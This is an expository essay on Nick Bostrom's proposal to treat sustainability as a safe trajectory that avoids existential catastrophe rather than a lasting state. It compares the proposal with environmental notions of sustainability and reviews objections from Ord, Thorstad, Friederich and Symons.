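# Bostrom's Dynamic Sustainability: Sustainability as a Safe Trajectory

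## The idea and the reasoning behind it

Dynamic sustainability is the view that whether humanity lives sustainably depends on where its development is likely to lead, not on how long its present condition could last. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that humanity should look for a *sustainable trajectory*, a course of development with a high probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, even if it passes through conditions that cannot last. This would replace the aim of approximating a *sustainable state*, a condition humanity could keep up for a long time. An economy that burns through a finite fuel might be on a sustainable trajectory, while a society in perfect balance with its surroundings might not.

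The proposal takes up only a couple of pages in a paper that mainly argues that preventing human extinction and comparable disasters deserves priority over other good causes. The proposal's vocabulary comes from that larger argument.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of *existential catastrophe*, which is the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. A peaceful and orderly arrangement would be an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroyed most of this potential, whereas a war that killed most people would not be one if the survivors eventually recovered. Bostrom refers to intelligent life because he sees no reason to think that the biological species *Homo sapiens* is what people have reason to value. If our descendants altered themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed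 with present-day humans, that alone would not be an existential catastrophe.

*Technological maturity* means having the capabilities for close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Bostrom's examples include self-replicating probes that settle space and computers that can emulate whole human brains. A civilisation qualifies even if it has built none of these, as long as it could build them quickly and easily if it chose to.

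*Maxipok* is Bostrom's rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. They should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He bases the rule on how many future lives such a catastrophe could prevent. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, there is room for at least 10^16 more lives of normal length, even without settlements in space. Bostrom assumes that a life is worth the same whenever someone lives it. He calls the rule at best a "prima facie suggestion", since there are other moral ends. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against a less hedged version, in which reducing existential risk is the *sole* priority for altruists who weigh all times equally. Its objection is that many actions could shape the long-term future in other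 ways.

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes by their relation to technological maturity. In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), an earlier survey, gives the example of an engineered virus that combines long latency with high mortality. In *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse permanently, cycle endlessly between collapse and recovery, or level off, for instance because a stable world regime blocks further technological change and uses ubiquitous surveillance to prevent its own overthrow. In *flawed realisation*, humanity reaches maturity, but in a badly flawed form. Machines that lack conscious experience might replace biological minds, for example, leaving a very wealthy world with, arguably, nobody to enjoy it. In *subsequent ruination*, humanity reaches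 maturity without such flaws but later loses its prospects permanently, perhaps to hostile extraterrestrials.

A permanently stagnant civilisation might last for hundreds of millions of years with clean rivers and a steady population, and by the everyday standard it would be highly sustainable. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe comparable in seriousness to extinction, because it would never be able to turn matter and energy into good lives on anything like the scale it could have reached. He doesn't judge a civilisation by how long it lasts, so a humanity that fulfils a reasonably large part of its potential and then perishes in the heat death of the universe would be an existential success in his terms.

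### Why keep options open

The argument for a sustainable trajectory starts from our ignorance about ethics. Bostrom imagines that a fully reliable genie offers humanity any future it wishes for, and that everyone agrees on one. There would still be a serious risk that the future people chose because it looked best was in fact dismally flawed. We may well be confused about what is valuable, and the best ends may be ones that nobody can yet imagine.

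If so, it is unwise to commit now to a particular picture of the good future. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more *option value*, and Bostrom applies the idea to humanity. He thinks the most promising way for the present generation to help the future is to ensure that a later humanity exists with great powers and the inclination to use them wisely. Any existential catastrophe would prevent that. So even a person who is unsure what the future is for has a reason to avoid one, whether or not they accept the calculation about 10^16 lives.

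Bostrom then describes the condition that humanity should want to reach. It has four parts:

- (a) far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgment, than people have now;
- (b) far greater ability to solve problems of global coordination;
- (c) far greater technological capability and physical resources;
- (d) values that the journey has not corrupted, and has if possible improved.

Coordination and capability enlarge the set of things humanity could do. Insight lets it predict where each option leads and understand what that would mean for human values. Uncorrupted values make it likely to want the right option once it sees it. A civilisation that had the rest but lacked uncorrupted values would skilfully pursue the wrong outcome, and its skill would make matters worse.

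### Why the order matters

Bostrom argues that more technology, coordination or insight is not always better, because the path humanity takes also matters. He draws the situation as a space with one axis for each of the three. He gives integrity of values no axis, though he says humanity needs it as much as the others. Humanity is at one point in this space and must reach a safe region while avoiding dangerous ones. The shortest line to the safe region may run through a dangerous one. A gain in technology can therefore leave humanity in a worse position, even though reaching the safe region requires far more technology than anyone has today.

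Bostrom compares the technological discoveries humanity could make to balls in an urn, which research draws out one after another. One of them may be a *black ball*, which he defines as an easy-to-make intervention that causes extremely widespread harm and against which effective defence is infeasible. If it also gives that power to a great many individuals, civilisation cannot last, because in a large enough population somebody will use it. As a made-up example, suppose one person in ten million would destroy civilisation given the means. If a thousand people have the means, the chance that such a person is among them is about one in ten thousand, but among a billion there will be about a hundred such people.

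The atomic bomb could have been a black ball, but nuclear weapons turned out to require weapons-grade fissile material, which is rare and expensive to make. This was luck, since nobody had checked beforehand that the physics would come out that way. A civilisation that keeps drawing from the urn without further protection is relying on similar luck each time.

The same discovery may be survivable if it comes after humanity has established effective global coordination, surveillance, or some way of restricting hazardous information, but may not be if it comes earlier. Bostrom had already described a case like this in 2002. He judged that a destructive self-replicating nanomachine would be considerably easier to develop than an effective defence against it, so he expected a period of vulnerability between the two.

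The urn is a good reason to put protection in place early, but a weaker reason to do so by any means. Surveillance might help contain a black ball, but the regime in Bostrom's stagnation scenario also uses it to make itself permanent. Later in the 2013 paper, Bostrom warns that people could exploit speculative talk of risk to justify oppressive security bureaucracies, and that the result could easily be a net *increase* in existential risk. A civilization that coordinates without insight, or in the service of bad values, can also be in a dangerous region.

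### The destination

Bostrom therefore concludes that humanity should maximise its chances of some day reaching technological maturity "in a way that is not dismally and irremediably flawed". An outcome is *dismally* flawed if it allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realised, and *irremediably* flawed if nobody can feasibly put it right. Technological maturity alone is not enough, because the world of unconscious machines is technologically mature and is one of the catastrophes that the trajectory is supposed to avoid.

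How well a mature civilisation is set up to use its resources matters far more than how soon it starts. Most of the resources it could ever use are so far away that it would need billions of years to gather even one per cent of them. Bostrom says that a delay of even several million years would be "brief" in this context.

Bostrom's proposal is ambiguous about which trajectory to look for. He describes it in one sentence as one that offers a *high probability* of avoiding existential catastrophe, and in another as one that will *minimise the risk*. The two descriptions agree only if some available trajectory is likely to avoid catastrophe. If humanity's best option carried a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, it would minimise the risk and would be the right choice under maxipok, but it would be odd to call it sustainable.

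### The rocket

Bostrom uses a rocket to explain the difference between a state and a trajectory. A rocket standing on its launch pad is in a fairly sustainable state, since it could stay there for a long time before wind and weather destroyed it. A rocket in space is also in a sustainable state, because it can travel weightless for a very long time. In mid-air, between the two, its state is unsustainable because its engines are burning fuel that will soon run out.

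The crew's better policy is to keep up enough thrust to escape Earth's gravity. This burns fuel faster, so the rocket enters a less sustainable state for a while in order to reach the most desirable sustainable one. Somebody who valued sustainable states might instead advise the crew to cut fuel consumption until the rocket was barely holding its position, which would let it stay there for longer. But a hovering rocket uses all its thrust to hold itself up. If it begins with nine-tenths of its mass as propellant and has an exhaust speed of three kilometres per second, it can hover for a little under twelve minutes before it falls, however well the crew handles the throttle.

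Bostrom spells out only one part of the comparison, that the present human condition is transitional, like the rocket's in mid-air. Other passages in his paper suggest the rest. The launch pad corresponds to humanity before it could destroy itself, when it survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years. Wind and weather correspond to asteroids, supervolcanoes and eventually the brightening sun. Lift-off arguably corresponds to the first atomic explosion in 1945. Space corresponds to technological maturity, if humanity reaches it in good condition. Bostrom expects risk to be low then, because humanity would have colonies on many worlds and so would survive a disaster on any one of them, and because few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered. Fuel fits the analogy most loosely, since it can stand for finite resources but also for the number of years humanity can expect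 to survive by luck.

Hovering would mean holding civilisation at about its present level, where it is powerful enough to ruin itself but lacks the protections that maturity might bring. Bostrom mentions that the British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change (2006) assumed a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of human extinction, which comes to 9.5 per cent over a century. The figure is a modelling assumption and deserves little trust. But if the risk stayed at that level, humanity's chance of surviving would fall below a half after about 700 years and below one per cent within 5,000. Using fewer resources would not change this unless it also reduced the yearly risk.

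Bostrom does not discuss whether the rocket could land again, with humanity giving up advanced technology, but his definitions answer part of the question. Giving it up for good would mean never reaching technological maturity, which is permanent stagnation, a kind of existential catastrophe. A thousand-year pause would not be an existential catastrophe, provided humanity survived it and then resumed development.

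Bostrom himself notes where the rocket analogy fails. Engineers can work out the best rate of fuel consumption for a rocket, but the problem of how to minimise existential risk, he writes, "has no known solution". More thrust is the right advice for a rocket because everybody knows which way is up, whereas humanity can move in at least three directions and has no map of the dangerous regions. A reader who takes "burn fuel faster" to mean "develop technology faster" brings back the assumption that the urn metaphor was meant to remove.

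### Drafts and the name

Bostrom already promised a new way of thinking about the ideal of sustainability in the abstract of his 2011 draft, *The concept of existential risk*. He did so again in the abstract of a revised version with a bolder title, *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity* (2011). When *Global Policy* published the paper in February 2013, the title called it a "global priority" instead of "the most important task". Bostrom had also changed his classification of existential risks since 2002, when he sorted them into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The earlier scheme used "posthumanity" as its threshold, and the later one uses technological maturity.

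In a summary of policy implications at the head of the published paper, Bostrom recommends that sustainability be "reconceptualised in dynamic terms". The phrase "dynamic sustainability" comes from later writers on his proposal, among them Friederich and Symons (2022) in *Operationalising sustainability*, also published in *Global Policy*. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has worked with Bostrom, uses a similar term, "existential sustainability", in *The Precipice* (2020). In the same passage, quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*, he proposes a strict budget of risk for the whole of humanity's future.

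Similar names also appear in fields with other concerns. *Dynamic Sustainabilities* (Leach, Stirling and Scoones, 2010) is about environment, poverty and social justice, and *The dynamic sustainability framework* (Chambers, Glasgow and Stange, 2013) is about how to keep health programmes going as their setting changes.

Friederich and Symons use the phrase "dynamic sustainability" somewhat differently than Bostrom's argument would suggest. Their abstract defines sustainable activities in the dynamic sense as those that can be expected to lead to trajectories with high *welfare*. This definition will usually agree with Bostrom's test if welfare is added up over all future people, because extinction would eliminate nearly the whole sum. The two may disagree if what matters is the average welfare of whoever is alive, since a short and happy future could then score better than a long one.

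## How it differs from environmental sustainability

In the simplest sense, a practice is sustainable if people can continue it indefinitely. This notion is the closest to the "sustainable state" that Bostrom wanted to replace. It works well for timber. If a forest grows by a million cubic metres of wood a year, foresters can cut that much every year without running out. But it works badly for copper or oil, because any constant rate of extraction, however low, will eventually empty a finite deposit, so no mining would count as sustainable if the definition were taken literally.

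Even for a forest, it can be unclear what counts as continuing a practice. As the climate warms, foresters may have to choose between replanting the same species and switching to trees that tolerate heat better. Friederich uses this example to argue that somebody must first decide which practices deserve to continue, and that the decision requires forecasts as well as values.

### Needs, capital and limits

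The best-known definition is far less strict. It comes from the World Commission on Environment and Development's *Our Common Future* (1987), usually called the Brundtland Report. Under this definition, development is sustainable if it meets people's needs today without leaving later generations less able to meet theirs. The report explicitly allows people to deplete minerals and fossil fuels, at a rate that depends on how critical the resource is, whether technology can slow its depletion, and how likely substitutes are. The stock should last until acceptable substitutes exist. A country could therefore meet this definition while burning gas for forty years, if it built a replacement during that time.

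Economists often restate the idea in terms of capital, meaning any stock that yields benefits over time, such as machines, roads, fisheries or ore. Under *weak sustainability*, the total value of capital must not fall, but people may run down one kind if they build up enough of another. Robert Solow defended a view of this sort in a 1991 lecture, *Sustainability: An Economist's Perspective*. He argued that we owe the future only the capacity to be as well off as we are, not any particular thing. He thought that leaving the world exactly as we found it was neither possible nor desirable, since it would mean building no roads or dams.

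Solow had already shown in 1974 that consumption could in theory stay constant for ever even if production always needs some of a finite resource. Suppose that output Q depends on machinery K and a yearly flow of ore R:

Q = K^a × R^b

Suppose also that the population is constant, technology does not improve and machines never wear out. If society invests its income from ore in new machinery, K keeps growing, and the same output needs less and less ore. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, every doubling of machinery cuts the ore required to an eighth. Ore use falls fast enough that the total ever used is finite, so a limited deposit can support some constant level of consumption forever. This result holds only if a is greater than b.

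It also assumes that machinery can replace ore without limit, which critics of weak sustainability deny. Daly (1974), in *The Economics of the Steady State*, accepted that people can replace one material with another, but argued that nothing can replace usable matter and energy in general. Under *strong sustainability*, people must therefore maintain *critical natural capital*, the parts of nature whose functions no human product can perform, even if they grow richer in other ways. Brundtland's commission similarly wrote that development must, at a minimum, not endanger the atmosphere, waters, soils and living beings that support life on Earth.

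Daly proposed a *steady-state economy*, in which the population and the stock of physical goods stay constant at some chosen level. People maintain both with as little *throughput* as possible, meaning the flow of materials and energy from mine to waste. He later illustrated this with a fleet of 1,000 cars. If each car lasts ten years, maintaining the fleet takes 100 new cars a year, but if each lasts twenty, it takes only 50, and people can drive just as much. Daly did not promise that such an economy would last for ever, since upkeep will require more and more energy and material as miners exhaust the richest ores. He wanted it to "die of old age" rather than of excessive growth. In *From a Failed-Growth Economy to a Steady-State Economy* (Daly 2010), he wrote of sustaining a sufficient stock of wealth and people "for a long time", which is nearly how Bostrom describes a sustainable state.

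*Planetary boundaries* are limits on nine processes that regulate the stability of the Earth system. Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed them in 2009, and Globaia's interactive guide, *Planetary Boundaries*, says that crossing them raises the risk of large-scale, abrupt or irreversible change. The aim is to keep the Earth system roughly in the stable condition of the past 11,000 years, in which civilisation developed. The September 2026 edition of the Planetary Health Check, a yearly assessment, reported that humanity has crossed seven of the nine boundaries. Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Erde am Limit* (2026) lists the seven as climate change, biosphere integrity, land use, freshwater, nutrient cycles, synthetic substances and ocean acidification, which was added in 2025. Pressure is still rising on all seven. The boundaries limit the effects of resource use on the planet, regardless of how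 much of a resource remains. For example, burning coal would be just as much of a concern if the supply were endless, because it releases carbon dioxide.

| Notion | What people should maintain | For how long | May they use up a finite resource? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite practice | The practice itself | Indefinitely | No |
| Needs-based (Brundtland) | The ability to meet needs | For all future generations | Yes, if substitutes arrive in time |
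| Weak sustainability | Total capital | Indefinitely | Yes, if other capital makes up for it |
| Strong sustainability | Critical natural capital | Indefinitely | Yes, unless it is critical |
| Steady-state economy | Constant stocks of goods and people | "For a long time" | Yes, but slowly |
| Planetary boundaries | Stable Earth-system conditions | No stated limit | Yes, if the side effects stay within bounds |
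| Bostrom's sustainable trajectory | A high chance of avoiding existential catastrophe | Up to technological maturity and after it | Yes, if this lowers the overall risk |

### Is Bostrom's contrast fair?

Describing environmental sustainability as static is unfair to the Brundtland Report. In it, the World Commission on Environment and Development denied that sustainable development is "a fixed state of harmony" and called it "a process of change". The Commission wanted the depletion of non-renewable resources to "foreclose as few future options as possible", which anticipates Bostrom's argument from option value by a quarter of a century. The Commission also considered development unsustainable if it makes a society more vulnerable to crises, and warned of nuclear winter and new life forms that could alter the course of evolution. Solow's view isn't static either, since he expected later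 generations to inherit a different mix of capital.

The contrast fits some of the other notions better. The indefiniteness test is static. Planetary boundaries are also static in their aim, although getting back inside seven of them would take enormous changes. Strong sustainability is static only about critical natural capital. *The Concept of Environmental Sustainability* (Goodland 1995), a review of the debate, held that countries and sectors will take different paths to environmental sustainability while the goal remains constant. Daly's economy keeps physical quantities constant but lets their quality improve. He also allowed the stocks to grow or shrink to a new level, as long as people treated this as a temporary transition between steady states.

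The Brundtland definition and weak sustainability already concern trajectories, but they require each generation to leave the next no less able to provide for itself. Bostrom instead judges a trajectory by where the whole course is likely to lead. Suppose a society's capital, on some index, is 100 in one generation, 70 in the next and 300 in the third, because the second generation spent heavily on getting past a serious danger. This breaks the rule of weak sustainability, but Bostrom could approve of it. A society that stays at 100 forever obeys the rule, but Bostrom would count this stagnation as an existential catastrophe if the society could never reach technological maturity.

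The Brundtland definition is a little harder to classify, because the commission also wanted development to enhance the *potential* of future people to meet their needs and aspirations. But the definition doesn't require humanity to reach technological maturity once everybody can live well. It also requires fairness among people alive now. Bostrom's test does not, so a trajectory could be very safe in his sense and still leave billions of people poor for a century.

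Someone who calls sustainability "dynamic" may hold any of these views. In *Dynamic Sustainabilities*, Leach, Scoones and Stirling use the word to describe social and ecological systems that keep changing, often unpredictably. They use the plural because different groups want to sustain different things and would choose different pathways. They do not rank pathways by the probability of existential catastrophe.

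### Mines and steady states

Friederich gives the expansion of mining for renewable energy as an example of a practice that cannot continue indefinitely but improves humanity's prospects. Turbines, solar panels and batteries need a lot of metal. Brundtland's commission was relaxed about minerals in 1987 partly because world consumption of most metals had been nearly constant, and the expansion of mining weakens that reason.

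However, the expansion need not last for ever. Suppose that a country builds up its stock of equipment over 25 years and that each piece lasts 25 years. While it builds, it must mine 4 per cent of the final stock's metal every year. Afterwards it must replace the same 4 per cent a year, but if it recovers nine-tenths of the metal from old equipment, it needs to mine only 0.4 per cent. Extrapolating from the first 25 years would therefore overestimate long-run demand tenfold. Even 0.4 per cent a year would eventually exhaust a finite deposit, though much more slowly, so the later stage also fails the strict test.

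Most of the other notions of sustainability would allow the mining under certain conditions. Weak sustainability requires the new equipment to be worth at least as much as the lost ore, and strong sustainability requires the mines to spare critical ecosystems. Under planetary boundaries, the effects are mixed, because the equipment cuts carbon emissions while the mines may put more pressure on land and fresh water. Bostrom's condition is in one respect the hardest to meet. Mining belongs on a sustainable trajectory in his sense only if that trajectory is likely to avoid existential catastrophe, and cleaner energy could make people much better off while barely changing the probability of such a catastrophe.

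A lasting steady-state economy comes about as close as any industrial economy could to being sustainable indefinitely, but it would be permanent stagnation if it prevented humanity from ever reaching technological maturity.

In *A Steady-State Economy* (2008), Daly rejects the idea that an economy must either grow or collapse. He compares a growth economy to an aeroplane, which crashes if it tries to hover, and a steady-state economy to a helicopter, which is designed to hover. A steady-state economy is therefore not a failed growth economy. This is a good reply to the point about fuel in Bostrom's rocket analogy, although a helicopter also needs fuel to stay in the air. It is a weaker reply to the point about risk, because a steady-state civilisation that still had nuclear weapons, or could still engineer viruses, would face those dangers every year for as long as it lasted.

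A steady-state economy need not rule out maturity. Maturity is a matter of capabilities, and Daly wanted knowledge to circulate freely and technology to improve. People in such an economy could learn much of what a mature civilisation would know, although they might lack the industry to use it quickly. Daly also allowed for growth to a new level when "technical and moral evolution" made it possible and desirable. Bostrom would not describe a steady state as permanent stagnation if it lasted ten thousand years and then gave way to a larger economy.

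Daly and Bostrom disagree more deeply about how many resources are available. Daly treated the economy as a subsystem of an Earth that receives almost no material from space, and he thought no technology could abolish scarcity in general. Bostrom counts resources that would take billions of years to gather. Both can accept the same physics and still reach very different conclusions about whether growth should stop here.

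Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) connected sustainable development with expansion into space in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*. The Fermi paradox is that nobody has seen signs of a civilisation spreading through the galaxy, though one could apparently do so in 1 to 100 million years and the galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old. They suggest that exponential growth may be unsustainable for intelligent civilisations in general. If so, fast-growing ones would collapse, and slow-growing ones might not have reached us yet. On Earth, at least, exponential growth in energy use cannot last long. Humanity's energy use is about a ten-thousandth of the energy the planet receives in sunlight, but at 2 per cent growth a year it would equal all of it in under 500 years.

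They argue that if humanity moved successfully to sustainable development, it could still colonise the galaxy, whereas a global collapse would remove that opportunity. Bostrom has little reason to object, since he thinks even a delay of several million years matters little compared with arriving safely. A sustainable state could therefore be one stage of a sustainable trajectory.

Haqq-Misra and Baum conclude only that the lack of observed extraterrestrial civilisations makes it more likely that humanity needs to change course. They note that an asteroid could destroy a civilisation that managed its resources perfectly. The limits to exponential growth might also lie beyond a single planet, so a civilisation could safely keep growing until it had filled its solar system. Exponential growth might even be sustainable although no civilisation has yet achieved it.

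Their argument also does not address the risk of waiting. If a slow-growing civilisation faced a 0.01 per cent risk of extinction each year, a tenth of the rate assumed in the Stern Review, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years. It might also lose the will to resume development. Slower growth keeps the option of expansion open only if the risk is low and institutions remain able to change policy.

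### Can anyone measure it?

A government that accepts Bostrom's aim still has to decide which mines, dams or laboratories serve it. Friederich and Symons ask whether any definition of sustainability could help with this. Their main example is the *investment taxonomy*, an official classification of economic activities that helps direct money towards sustainable ones. The European Union's Taxonomy for Sustainable Activities is perhaps the most prominent such taxonomy.

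Friederich thinks such schemes are appealing because they seem to offer a shortcut. The future is notoriously hard to predict, but sustainable practices seem to be good for it and fairly easy to identify. If so, we can help future people without having to predict very much.

Friederich and Symons argue that the shortcut fails whichever kind of definition a government chooses. The government can require people to preserve some form of capital, such as a stock of natural resources. Assessors can measure that capital with replicable procedures, but there is no reason to believe that preserving it will maximise the expected welfare of future generations. Or the government can define sustainable activities dynamically, as those that can be expected to lead to good trajectories. This is the right aim, but there is no replicable test for it. Two competent assessors may disagree about whether a dam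 is sustainable because they expect different futures or value different things, and measuring the dam more carefully will not resolve their disagreement.

In their policy recommendations, Friederich and Symons conclude that taxonomies of sustainable investment will remain politically contested. They would prefer governments to use a narrow class of measures, such as life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions, which are counted from a product's raw materials through to its disposal. Friederich adds that governments should keep deliberating about environmental futures and not impose their own vision of sustainability on communities elsewhere.

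The objection to capital-based definitions holds them to a very high standard, since a measure can fail to *maximise* welfare and still be worth having. If losing topsoil reliably leads to hunger, a government should keep track of topsoil, even though no single stock captures everything that future people will need. The objection to dynamic definitions rests on concrete examples, which are better evidence that a test is hard to devise than that it is impossible. Friederich and Symons are not quite consistent about this. They write in their abstract that dynamic sustainability cannot "readily" be operationalised, which is easier to defend than the unqualified claim in their policy recommendations.

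From Bostrom's point of view, narrow measures of sustainability are limited because they can miss serious dangers. For example, a laboratory that engineers dangerous viruses may have very low life-cycle emissions. Friederich and Symons accept this limitation and argue that a narrow measure should not be treated as a judgment of sustainability as a whole.

A defender of Bostrom can accept most of this. Bostrom proposed an aim for humanity, not a rule for classifying investments, and he admitted that nobody knows how to minimise existential risk. Doctors have no single replicable measure of health, but they still aim at it, and they measure blood pressure because it affects health. Friederich and Symons need a similar aim, because they recommend measuring emissions in order to avoid dangerous climate change, and that already involves a judgement about where the world is heading. The defender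 could add other narrow measures, such as the number of nuclear warheads or the share of large asteroids that astronomers have tracked, and drop any that proved to have little bearing on existential risk.

This reply would let a minister call almost any project dynamically sustainable by telling a hopeful story about where it leads. If the story turns out to be false, the resource the project used up is still gone. A capital-based rule would at least require the minister to show that something of equal value had replaced it. So a defender of dynamic sustainability should probably ask for stronger evidence when a project uses up something irreplaceable, and Bostrom's own case for keeping options open supports this.

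Friederich agrees with Bostrom that humanity may sometimes have to use up finite resources to reduce existential risk, but considers "dynamical sustainability" a misnomer. This is hard to dispute as a point about ordinary English, because few people would say that a mining boom sustains anything. A defender of Bostrom could reply that the boom helps sustain humanity's potential, an idea that Ord's phrase "existential sustainability" conveys more clearly. The defender could also drop the word "sustainability", since Bostrom's argument for preferring a safe trajectory does not depend on it.

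## The premises and the objections to them

Bostrom's argument for seeking a sustainable trajectory depends on four premises: the present human condition cannot last, technological maturity would be safer, maturity is the right goal, and the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is the right measure of a trajectory. The argument depends most on the premise about safety, because if existential risk stays at its present level forever, every trajectory eventually ends in catastrophe and none is sustainable.

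### The present condition cannot last

Bostrom has argued that the longer the period one considers, the less likely humanity's technology is to stay between the minimum needed for survival and technological maturity. Baum, Armstrong, Ekenstedt and colleagues (2019) came to a similar view in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*. They wrote that civilisation might stay roughly as it is, suffer a catastrophe, go through a radical technological transformation, or spread into space. They thought it unlikely to stay as it is into the distant future, especially given slow astronomical changes such as the brightening of the sun.

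The sun should leave Earth habitable for something like a billion years, so it gives humanity no reason to hurry. The premise that humanity's present condition is unsustainable matters in practice only if that condition is likely to end within centuries or millennia, and the main reason to believe it will is the risks humanity has created for itself. Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand and the total risk at one in six. The philosopher David Thorstad cites both figures in *High risk, low reward* (2023), a critique of the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. If the natural risk stayed constant and were the only one, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years. At one in six per century, it would have an even chance of lasting less than 400 years. Ord's one in six is a personal judgement, but even a much lower figure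 would make the present far more dangerous than a time when humanity faced only natural risks.

One objection to the rocket analogy is that a civilisation, unlike a rocket in mid-air, can perhaps land by returning to an earlier condition. A complete landing looks very hard, because billions of people eat food grown with synthetic fertiliser and the knowledge of how to make weapons would outlast the factories. Partial landings have happened, though. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, and governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. South Africa could build its weapons again, so such a step lowers the risk without fully returning the country to its earlier condition.

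The political scientist Rasmus Karlsson instead compares modernity to an aircraft accelerating along a runway. The pilots can stop until they reach a certain speed, after which they have to take off. If humanity has not reached that speed, the advice to use more thrust is premature. The image works better for single technologies than for civilisation as a whole, because humanity can slow or stop one technology while continuing with another. Nuclear weapons left the runway in 1945, but a weapon nobody has built yet may still be on it.

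Bostrom can accept this, since he does not count a temporary pause as a catastrophe. He also counts a civilisation that levels off for good as a form of permanent stagnation, so he must think humanity could stay between bare survival and maturity. He needs only the weaker claim that humanity is unlikely to stay safely where it is by default.

### The destination is safer

Bostrom's reasons for expecting a mature civilisation to be safer include space colonies, better foresight, and the shrinking number of dangerous inventions left to make. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay that builds on Bostrom's urn metaphor, starts from the assumption that technological maturity is desirable and stable, even if the path there is dangerous.

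How safe would it have to be? Ord's term for the aim is *existential security*, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Getting there means surviving the immediate danger and also building safeguards that last. *What is existential security* quotes his arithmetic. If humanity cut the risk to 1 per cent per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5 per cent of the time it has already survived. If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be

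(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.5%

The risks in this series never add up to more than 10 per cent, however many centuries pass, so the chance of survival never drops below 90 per cent. This is what Ord means by "existential sustainability". He treats risk as a non-renewable resource, and calls a future unsustainable if its accumulated risk climbs towards 100 per cent.

The fall in risk can be slower than Ord's. If the risk in century *n* were 1 per cent divided by *n*, catastrophe would eventually be certain, but humanity would still have about an 85 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. Risk also doesn't have to fall for ever if humanity's time is limited anyway. *What is existential security* gives the example of a constant yearly risk of one in 100 trillion, which adds up to about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

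Ord thinks it may be easier than it sounds to keep risk falling. An institution that manages risk well this century may still be doing so in the next, so constant effort could keep reducing risk. The number of new dangers may also be limited, with no more to come once humanity reaches a technological ceiling. But a ceiling mainly removes *transition risk*, which humanity runs once when passing from one condition to another. *State risk* accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a given condition, and a mature civilisation would still be able to make every weapon it had ever discovered. It would be safe only if its defences and politics were good enough for it to live with that ability indefinitely.

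Thorstad's paper shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value *v*, and that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

The value of the future is only 4*v* at a risk of 20 per cent, but 9,999*v* at 0.01 per cent. Suppose humanity removes all of this century's risk but none of the later risk. At 20 per cent, the value of the future rises from 4*v* to 5*v*, a gain of *v*. The gain is also *v* at any other level of risk, because when there is more risk to remove this century, the future saved by removing it is shorter.

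More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 49,950*v* when the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, but only 4.5*v* when it is 20 per cent. If every century has the same value, cutting the risk in *every* century from 20 per cent to 2 per cent still adds only 45*v*.

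Pessimists about the present can avoid this result by adopting the *time of perils* hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk in Thorstad's model, assuming a risk of 20 per cent per century until the perilous period ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 2 centuries | Peril lasts 10 centuries | Peril lasts 50 centuries |
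|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

The stakes are very high only if the dangerous period is short and the period after it is very safe. If the dangerous period lasted 50 centuries, humanity would have about one chance in 70,000 of surviving it, so the safety of the later period would be almost irrelevant.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. Space colonies would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but most pessimists worry far more about engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, which could also reach Mars. Colonies light-years apart might be safe from each other, but humanity won't have them for many millennia. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad replies that they do not explain how this would reduce risk by several orders of magnitude.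 If humanity became completely united, a country with 5 per cent of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to protect as it does now, and China and India, with about a sixth each, would have about six times as many. By this reasoning, unity might make reducing existential risk some twenty times as important to a large country, but not thousands of times.

He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In Aschenbrenner's model, existential risk depends on consumption *C* and on the output *H* of a sector devoted to safety:

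risk = δ × C^ε / H^β

Here δ, ε and β are constants. As people grow richer, they gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose, so an optimally run society shifts workers and research into safety. Risk may rise for a while, but under certain conditions it then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the gravest risks come from technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. Societies may also fail to spend optimally on safety, since every country would prefer others to pay.

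These are good objections to particular arguments for the hypothesis, but they don't show that risk will stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that a constant rate makes sense only if one is sure of it. Suppose the true yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then about 18 per cent, almost entirely because the lower rate might be correct. Averaging the two rates first would give 0.4 per cent. The reply also points out that some feared dangers may not exist and others may be transition risks. It gives a subjective probability of 5 to 10 per cent that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. One candidate is a benign superintelligent AI that permanently neutralises other threats. Thorstad's paper explicitly leaves aside the argument from AI, which may be the most important one.

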